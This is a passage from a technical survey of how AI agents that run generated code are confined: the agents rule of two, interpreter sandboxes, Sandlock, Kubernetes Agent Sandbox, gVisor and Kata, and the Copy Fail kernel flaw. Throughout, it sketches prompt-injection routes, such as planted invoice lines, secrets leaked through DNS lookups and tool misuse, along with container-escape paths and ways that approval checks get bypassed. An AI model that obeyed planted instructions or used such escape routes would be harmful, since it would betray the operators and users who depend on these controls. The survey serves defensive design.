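Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps developers find such combinations before an attacker does. It concerns three properties of an agent, called A, B and C.

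- **A:** The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone finds a way to reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

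The invoice agent has A, because suppliers write the invoices, and B, because the invoices contain confidential prices. If `draftEmail` sent the email, the agent would also have C. Because it only creates a draft, the clerk sees each message before it leaves the company. Meta counts an email assistant with a similar arrangement as having only A and B.

The clerk's check is reliable only if the clerk pays attention, and Meta warns that a user may confirm an action without checking it. The developer can rely less on the clerk by limiting what the functions available to the generated code can do.

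- `draftEmail` could take a name from the company's list of employees and look up the address itself. This is enough when all the emails are internal.
- If the agent also has to write to suppliers, `readInvoices` could return one supplier's invoices per session, and `draftEmail` could address only that supplier. A planted line could then reveal little that the supplier didn't already know. Looking up the address alone wouldn't achieve this, since a dishonest supplier is on the company's list too.
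- `readInvoices` could return only amounts and dates, checked by the host, so that suppliers' sentences never enter the interpreter. This largely removes property A, but the agent can't read an invoice with an unusual layout.

Another approach is to finish writing the program before opening any invoices. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests this with Baya, a web agent that writes its whole program before reading any web content. In 616 of 627 runs, the program ran without passing retrieved content to any model. In the other 11, a model without tools did a narrow job, such as classifying a review, and returned a value to the program. These figures don't measure how many attacks failed, but content that never reaches a model can't change the program. If the clerk's first program fails, however, the error message may carry some of an invoice's text to the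 model that writes the second.

Developers using LangChain can normally set a tool to wait for a person's approval, but according to LangChain's documentation, this setting does not apply when interpreter code calls the tool. If a developer relied on the setting and gave the program a function for sending emails, the program could send them without approval. The clerk's draft avoids this problem because a person sends it afterwards, outside the interpreter.

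A newer option for reading and writing files also bypasses both approvals and file permissions. LangChain advises developers to leave it off if their agents depend on either. The runtime can already wait for a person, since Lovell describes saving a paused program's memory and resuming the program days later. However, the approval setting isn't connected to calls made from code.

The rule of two also doesn't cover mistakes. A program with no malicious code can still add up the wrong column or draft an email to the wrong manager, and Meta says developers need other protections against such errors.

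### Start-up times, missing libraries and extra functions

Pydantic measured how long it takes to get a new sandbox and to run ten short Python commands in it. Most of the tests ran on one laptop, many with a single sample per new sandbox. Monty was the fastest entry, and Pydantic sells support for it.

| Where the Python code runs | New sandbox | Ten short commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, with a worker process ready | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
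| Standard Python in Wasm, compiled ahead of time | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| An ordinary Python process with no isolation | 30 ms | 180 ms |
| A Docker container | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| A hosted sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide on a server | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The last column favours Monty because it kept its variables between commands, while the test made the others repeat all the earlier commands each time. Python in Wasm can keep its variables too, as it does in Willison's package. Still, standard Python in Wasm took no longer than an ordinary process and started far sooner than a container. Wasm code generally runs somewhat slower than ordinary compiled code, but these commands are too short to show how much slower.

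Monty is fast partly because it doesn't use Wasm. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the isolation comes from the interpreter, which has no operation for opening a file or a network connection. But a bug in Monty could let a program take over the worker process, which has the same operating-system privileges as the application.

Missing libraries are often a bigger problem than speed.

- Monty runs part of the Python language and no third-party libraries.
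- MicroPython includes only a small part of Python's standard library.
- Standard Python in Wasm accepts packages written purely in Python, but those with parts in C need a special build. Network connections, new processes and threads all fail.
- Pyodide supports almost all libraries. NVIDIA's example of a failure is a program that stops because a module is missing, which in that case was a hacking tool.
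- Monperrus's agent can use small Rust packages, but not those that run a script while they are built or depend on many others.

The program that reads scanned invoices would run into this problem, because character recognition needs a large library. The developer could run the library on the host and give the interpreter a function that takes an image and returns its text. That works, but the library then runs outside the sandbox, where a malicious image could exploit a flaw in it.

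Every granted function adds work of this kind. Someone has to decide what it may access, check its arguments and limit how often a program can call it. Nobody appears to have measured how much time this takes. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, a system that handles part of this work in one place. Its programs run in Wasm and make all outside calls through a single function, so the host can inspect each call. The host also records which changes a program has completed. If the program fails and runs again, the host returns the earlier result instead of repeating the change, so a retry wouldn't create a second copy of the clerk's draft.

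### When an agent needs a whole computer

A coding agent that fixes a bug usually has to install the project's packages, compile the code and run its tests. The tests may start a database, open network connections and write temporary files. An interpreter without processes or threads can't do this. The developer could add a function that runs any shell command on the host, but then the generated code could do everything the host can do.

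LangChain recommends its interpreter for combining tool calls and processing data. It recommends a full sandbox for shell commands, package installation and tests, and sells remote containers for those tasks.

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) argues for giving models a computer for general tasks too. In the paper, models work in a container with a terminal, a file editor and network access. Separate system images for thousands of tasks can take up to 6 TB, whereas the paper's shared image takes about 1.1 GB. With a full computer, the developer also does not have to predict which functions a task will need, and the model can use the command-line programs it knows from training.

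An agent can use both an interpreter and a container. The invoice program could stay in an interpreter with its two functions, while the agent tests a new character-recognition library in a container that holds no invoices or company passwords. The code in that container still starts with a shell, a file system and perhaps a network connection, so the developer has to remove whatever the test doesn't need.

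## Sandlock and Kubernetes Agent Sandbox: isolation by the operating system and by a separate kernel

Sandlock, released in May 2026, is for agents that need access to more of the operating system than an interpreter offers. It uses features built into Linux to confine their commands on a developer's own computer. Kubernetes Agent Sandbox is for server clusters that many people share, and it can give each sandbox a separate kernel.

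### System calls and the shared kernel

A program can add up forty invoices by itself, but it needs the kernel to open the files, contact another machine or start a second program. It makes these requests through system calls, which are numbered and take arguments such as a file name. The kernel checks that the program has permission, does the work and returns the result. Linux has more than 400 system calls.

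Code in a container makes system calls to the same kernel as every other program on the machine. The container software only configures the kernel to limit which files, processes and network connections the container's programs can see. This isolation depends on the kernel having no serious flaw in any call the code can make. The kernel controls the whole machine, so one such flaw can let the code take over the host and every other container on it.

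A filter reduces this risk by blocking system calls that the code doesn't need, though the containers in IBM's penetration tests had almost no filtering. A stronger protection is to have something other than the host's kernel handle the calls.

### Sandlock's rules for a developer's machine

Wang and Zheng assume that an attacker may have written the confined code or supplied the data it reads. They trust the kernel, the agent program and Sandlock's supervisor, a process that runs outside the sandbox. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, side channels and attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources.

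Sandlock needs no administrator rights, which developers often lack on their work computers. It combines three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it decides | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Limits that are known in advance | The program may read the invoice folder but not the clerk's other files |
| seccomp filter | Which system calls to refuse outright or send to the supervisor | The kernel refuses calls on a fixed list |
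| Supervisor | Requests that depend on details known only at run time | The program may contact the exchange-rate service but no other host |

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program give up access to files and network ports, for itself and for everything it starts. The kernel then enforces these limits without involving the supervisor. seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls. Sandlock won't start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because it would have to run with weaker rules.

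The supervisor also counts processes and memory use to enforce limits on them. Wang and Zheng consider these limits good enough for buggy code but recommend the kernel's own resource controls against a determined attacker.

### Deciding on a command when it starts

Sandlock can remove network access after a package is installed and before the tests run, because the program has to make a system call to start the test runner. When it does, the supervisor runs a function supplied by the agent's developer.

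1. The program asks the kernel to start a command and gives its arguments.
2. The seccomp filter pauses the request and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments in memory.
4. It reads the arguments and passes them to the developer's function, which can allow the command, refuse it or tighten the rules for the rest of the run, for example by removing network access.
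5. If the function allows the command, the kernel reads the arguments again and starts it.

Without step 3, another thread could change the arguments after the supervisor reads them but before the kernel does. isolated-vm had the same kind of gap between check and use when it read a list twice. If Sandlock can't freeze everything that shares the memory, it refuses the command.

When a confined program requests a network connection, the supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection on the program's behalf. The program can change its own copy of the address afterwards, but this doesn't affect the connection.

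Wang and Zheng warn against using a command's name as a security boundary, because an attacker can rename a forbidden program or write an equivalent one. The command filter in IBM's issue assistant relied on names and options. Sandlock uses a command's arguments only to decide when to tighten the rules, which the kernel and the supervisor enforce whatever the program is called.

### Separating the invoices from the network

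Sandlock can divide a task into stages connected by pipes, which carry one program's output to the next program's input. Each stage runs as a separate group of processes with its own rules. Sandlock could divide the invoice example like this.

1. The first stage contacts the exchange-rate service. It has no access to the invoice folder.
2. It writes the rates to a pipe.
3. The second stage reads the rates and the invoices and calculates the total. It has no network access.

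If an invoice contains a planted instruction and the second stage follows it, that stage still can't send the invoices anywhere. The first stage could send data out, but it never receives any invoices. The kernel enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting the planted text.

The direction of the pipe matters because if a third stage had to email the total to a manager, the second stage could put the suppliers' prices in its output instead of a number. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what each stage can access but doesn't check what passes through the pipe. The developer could add a check that accepts only a number. The developer also has to divide the task sensibly, which is hard when one step needs both private data and the network.

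Sandlock can also redirect a program's file writes to a separate layer, so the developer can review the changes before keeping or discarding them. If a program deleted the invoice folder by mistake, the developer could discard the deletion. Sandlock can't undo network actions such as sending an email. According to a July 2026 finding, a trusted program outside a sandbox may later run a file written by code inside it, which is another reason to inspect new files before keeping them. Semantic Kernel's download helper had created this kind of risk because it could save a script from a cloud session into a start-up folder.

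### Sandlock's tests and overhead

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of Sandlock's rules, and all ten gave the right result. Programs could read and write only where they had permission, and could connect only to a listed host. One stage could read a private folder that another couldn't. The limits on processes and memory also worked. However, the checks covered only simple cases, and the evaluation didn't include any attempts to break out of the sandbox.

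The performance tests ran on one laptop-class machine, and Wang's employer, Multikernel Technologies, publishes Sandlock. Starting a trivial command under Sandlock took about 6 ms, roughly 5 ms more than without a sandbox, and Docker took about 44 times as long. Redis, a database that answers many small requests, ran at its normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of that speed under Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle each network message itself, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This delay is negligible for an agent that waits a second or more for a model's answer.

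An agent that ran forty commands a minute, each in a new Docker container that took 300 ms to start, would wait twelve seconds of that minute, compared with about a quarter of a second with Sandlock. This comparison somewhat overstates Docker's delay, because an agent can start one container at the beginning of a task and run all its commands there. But then it can't give each command different limits, and files left by one command remain available to the next.

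Python, Node.js and two common build and test tools ran without changes once they had access to their temporary folders. Wang and Zheng haven't yet tested the many less common tools that agents use.

### What coding agents use

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found very different kinds of isolation.

| How the agent confines commands | Agents |
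|---|---|
| No isolation | Aider, Gemini CLI, OpenCode |
| A new shell process for each command | mini-swe-agent |
| An operating-system sandbox | Codex CLI |
| A Docker container | AutoCodeRover, DARS-Agent, OpenHands, Prometheus, SWE-agent |
| A history that can undo file changes | Cline |
| File changes kept in memory | Moatless Tools |
| Not needed, because the model runs no commands | Agentless |

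Like Sandlock, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses Landlock on Linux. It uses a comparable feature on macOS. It also has a second model rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks calls that score above 80. No other agent in the survey used a model for this purpose.

The agents without a sandbox rely mainly on people. Aider's user chooses the files and reviews the changes, while Gemini CLI and OpenCode have rules about which tools need approval. Cline also asks for approval, and it records changes without touching the user's own version history. Restoring files from this record can't undo a leak, so it protects against mistakes better than against attacks.

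Rombaut concludes that interactive agents don't yet share a standard form of isolation. The survey describes one version of each agent, so some may have changed since. It also leaves out Claude Code, Cursor and other products whose source code wasn't available.

### A sandbox as a Kubernetes resource

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers on a cluster of servers. It groups them into pods of one or more containers that run together. As Kubernetes (2026) explains, its existing features suit agents poorly because an agent keeps its own files and identity, sits idle most of the time and then has to respond quickly. Administrators could approximate this by combining three kinds of Kubernetes object for each agent, but managing thousands of these combinations would be a lot of work.

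Agent Sandbox replaces the combination with a single object, the Sandbox. The administrator describes the environment, and a program called a controller creates it and keeps the cluster consistent with the description. The project is young, and Kuo (2026), in *Agent Sandbox updates*, announced version 0.4.3 on 1 May.

A new pod takes about a second to start, which the maintainers consider too slow for an agent, according to Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes Builds a Sandbox CRD for AI Agents*. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation shows how a pool of waiting sandboxes avoids the delay.

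1. An administrator writes a template that sets the software and limits.
2. A warm pool starts several sandboxes from the template before anyone needs them.
3. When a session begins, the agent's software submits a claim.
4. The controller assigns one of the waiting sandboxes to that claim.

The waiting sandboxes use memory, and they save less time if the program needs a library that isn't installed. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Readie* that a single prepared image is either too large to start quickly or too small to contain what most programs need. Their system keeps a set of small snapshots, each with the software that one group of programs tends to use. They chose the contents by studying 15,000 scripts. Compared with existing methods using the same amount of storage, this made start-up 3 to 22 times faster and the whole run 1.3 to 3.3 times faster.

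A Sandbox can last for months, which suits an agent that must remember its work. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a reference architecture published in October, instead recommends a new Sandbox for each session in which an agent runs generated code. Files from one user's session then can't influence the next, as leftover files on IBM's tested platform might have. A cluster can support both uses, keeping a long-lived agent in one Sandbox and running its generated programs in disposable ones.

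### gVisor or Kata Containers

The strength of a Sandbox object's isolation depends on the runtime, the software that starts the container. The administrator chooses the runtime by naming it in the object's description. If the description doesn't name one, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default, which usually starts an ordinary container that shares the server's kernel.

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a program called the Sentry between the code and the host's kernel. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes how it works. When the code makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts it and does most of the work that Linux would have done. A separate program, the Gofer, handles files. The code can therefore ask to open a file in the usual way without its request going directly to the host's kernel. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, so it can't see the kernel's records about other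 sandboxes.

The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some operations. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) found in *AI Code Sandboxes* that the Sentry's filter permits 84 system calls.

Kata Containers runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel (the guest kernel). The code makes ordinary system calls, which the guest kernel handles. To reach the host, the code would have to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that provides the machine's virtual disk and network connection. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor for microVMs, can make only 55 kinds of system call to the host.

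gVisor doesn't have to start a guest kernel, but programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some build tools depend on details that the Sentry may not reproduce. Kata's guest kernel is real Linux, so it should run more software unchanged. It needs a server that supports virtual machines, plus memory for each additional kernel.

Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for several kinds of isolation.

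| Isolation | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firecracker | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

They describe their measurements only for Sandlock and a standard Docker installation, so the other rows are rough guides. Firecracker's time doesn't include the time Kubernetes or Kata adds, so a Kata pod will probably take longer. Podala Narasimha lists the run-time overhead of gVisor and Kata among the things that still need measuring.

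The choice may also depend on the cloud provider. Google's Kubernetes service offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor, and Microsoft's offers Kata. According to Podala Narasimha, Amazon's service had no managed option in late 2026, so its customers had to install and update either runtime themselves.

A separate kernel can also isolate agents on a developer's computer. *SideKernel* (2026) runs coding agents in microVMs on macOS. The paper argues that this exposes less of the host than sandboxes that share the host's kernel, but leaves a comparison with macOS's built-in sandbox to later research.

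### What a separate kernel changed for Copy Fail

On 29 April 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a Linux kernel flaw that affected nearly every Linux system built since 2017. A Theori researcher found it with help from an AI tool that analyses source code.

The Linux kernel keeps copies of recently used files in an area of memory called the page cache, so that programs can read them quickly. A mistake in one of the kernel's encryption features let any program change four bytes in the cached copy of any file it could read. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* explains that an attacker could alter a program that runs with administrator rights and so obtain those rights. The file on disk did not change, so checking the disk would not reveal the alteration.

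Containers on a server share its kernel and therefore its page cache, so the flaw could also help code escape from a container.

| Where the untrusted code runs | Which kernel the flaw affects | Likely result of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | Administrator rights on the host |
| MicroVM or Kata Containers | The guest's | Administrator rights inside that virtual machine |
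| gVisor | Usually neither, as the Sentry answers the calls | The attack usually fails |

CERT/CC confirms the result for virtual machines. The guest kernel has the flaw, but the hardware keeps the guest's memory apart from the host's, so the attacker can't use Copy Fail to get out of the virtual machine. The row for gVisor is based on Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who reasoned from gVisor's design and didn't run the attack.

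The virtual machine protects the host and the other virtual machines on it, but an attacker who controls the guest kernel can read everything inside that virtual machine. If a company puts thirty customers' containers in one virtual machine, Copy Fail could expose all thirty. Many Kubernetes servers in the cloud are virtual machines that run many containers, so each sandbox needs its own kernel to protect customers from each other.

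Linux's developers added the fix for Copy Fail to the main source code on 1 April, but *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, reported on 30 April that no distribution had yet released a fixed kernel. A working exploit was already public. CERT-EU advised administrators to prioritise Kubernetes servers and the machines that build and test software, because both often run other people's code.

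Administrators could block the attack even on a shared kernel. The attack had to open a rarely used type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. CERT-EU recommended a seccomp filter that blocks this type, which prevents the attack even on an unpatched kernel. A container with a strict allowlist of socket types would have been safe before anybody knew about the flaw, whereas administrators could only add a filter for this specific type after the warning was published. A separate kernel protected the host without anyone having to predict which feature was faulty.

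### Flaws in the isolation software

The software that separates the code from the host can also have flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted those made public between May 2024 and May 2026.

| Software | Published flaws | Flaws classed as escapes or possible escapes |
|---|---|---|
| runc, which starts ordinary containers | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine monitor | 2 | 1 |

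The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period, though most wouldn't help code escape from a container. The counts for the isolation software are too small to rank the four programs, and they partly depend on how closely people have looked for flaws. But the microVM flaws, all from 2026, matter because Firecracker had no published flaw of this kind in the study's earlier review. One, in the tool that launches Firecracker on the host, could let an attacker overwrite the host's files. The other two could corrupt the monitor's memory. Nobody had published a complete attack that used them to run code on the host.

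How quickly a product adopts fixes may matter more than which type of isolation it uses. Arrakis, a sandbox product, had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which twelve newer versions came out, two of them with security fixes. E2B's self-hosted sandbox had used the same Firecracker build for 399 days. Daytona, which is based on ordinary containers, had all the recent runc fixes in its standard installation.

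Daytona started its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual seccomp filter, and operators couldn't attach another without changing the source code. So they couldn't have applied CERT-EU's recommended filter to those containers, but they could still have disabled the faulty kernel feature on the server.

Sandboxes may also leak information even when no code escapes. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* warns that sandboxes started from the same image can share stored files, and that the time it takes to read these files may reveal something about another sandbox's activity.

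### Limits on network destinations

Neither a system call filter nor a separate kernel stops code from sending an invoice to a stranger over a permitted connection. Preventing this requires limits on network access. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for agents, notes that the usual method is a list of allowed domain names.

Sandlock looks up each allowed name once, when the sandbox starts, and then permits only the addresses it found. An attacker who controls a domain therefore can't redirect the program to a different address while it runs. Fixed addresses suit a command that lasts a few seconds. In a session that lasts for days, a legitimate service may change its address, so Podala Narasimha recommends network rules that update when the name's address changes.

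Allowing a destination by name often isn't specific enough. According to a July 2026 finding, an allowed service can give a sandbox access to destinations that aren't on its list. Sandlock can narrow the permission by checking the type of web request and the path, for example to let a program download exchange rates but not upload anything. To do this for encrypted connections, Sandlock has to decrypt them, and the program must accept a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Otherwise Sandlock can check only the destination.

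Podala Narasimha's example policy lets an agent contact only the cluster's name service, a gateway to its tools and one model provider. The disposable sandboxes for generated code normally get no outside access. However, the policy still lets the agent look up any domain name. If the name service passes these requests to the internet, an attacker could plant an instruction telling the agent to put a secret in a name it looks up, in much the same way as with the flaw in Claude Code. Restricting lookups to names on the allowlist would close this route, but the model provider would still receive whatever the agent puts in its prompts.

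### Credentials outside the sandbox

The invoice program may need a paid exchange-rate service that requires an access key. If the key is in the sandbox, any code running there can read it, no matter how well the sandbox is isolated from the host. An attacker could then use the key from another machine long after the sandbox is gone.

The alternative is to keep the key in a program outside the sandbox. When the code requests an exchange rate, the outside program checks the request, adds the key and returns only the rate. In Podala Narasimha's architecture, the outside programs are tool servers, which fetch credentials from a secure store and never include them in their replies. The sandboxes also lack the token that Kubernetes gives pods by default. *Tracekit Box* aims to let an agent use credentials that never enter its microVM, and keeps a signed record of each decision to allow or refuse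 a request.

An agent that never receives a key can't leak it, but it can still misuse the service that the key unlocks. If a tool server will delete any database on request, an attacker who plants an instruction can have one deleted without knowing the password. The gateway in Podala Narasimha's design therefore checks each tool's arguments. For instance, it would let an agent change how many copies of a service are running, but not reduce the number to zero. When an action needs a person's approval, the approval covers only those exact arguments and then expires. The clerk in the invoice example would have had to approve the second program separately.

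### How far the reference architecture has been tested

Podala Narasimha designs every safeguard assuming that an attacker already controls the agent. In one scenario, a malicious program tries to steal a token and then attack the kernel. The token is absent, a monitoring tool stops any process that looks for it, gVisor or Kata protects the host's kernel, and the program can't contact its author because it has no network access.

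This scenario, like the other three, is an analysis on paper. Podala Narasimha also matches ten types of threat with the controls meant to stop them, but the matches are the author's own judgement. The paper reports no attack success rates, delays, costs or red-team tests. The individual tools are widely used, so the main untested questions are whether they work together as intended and whether administrators can keep so many separate rules consistent.

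Podala Narasimha proposes planting instructions in a cluster's logs and tool descriptions, then measuring how often attacks succeed with different controls in place. Another experiment would test whether each remaining control can stop an attack alone when the controls that normally stop it first are switched off. The proposals also include timing sandboxes with and without a warm pool, and counting the approvals each incident requires.
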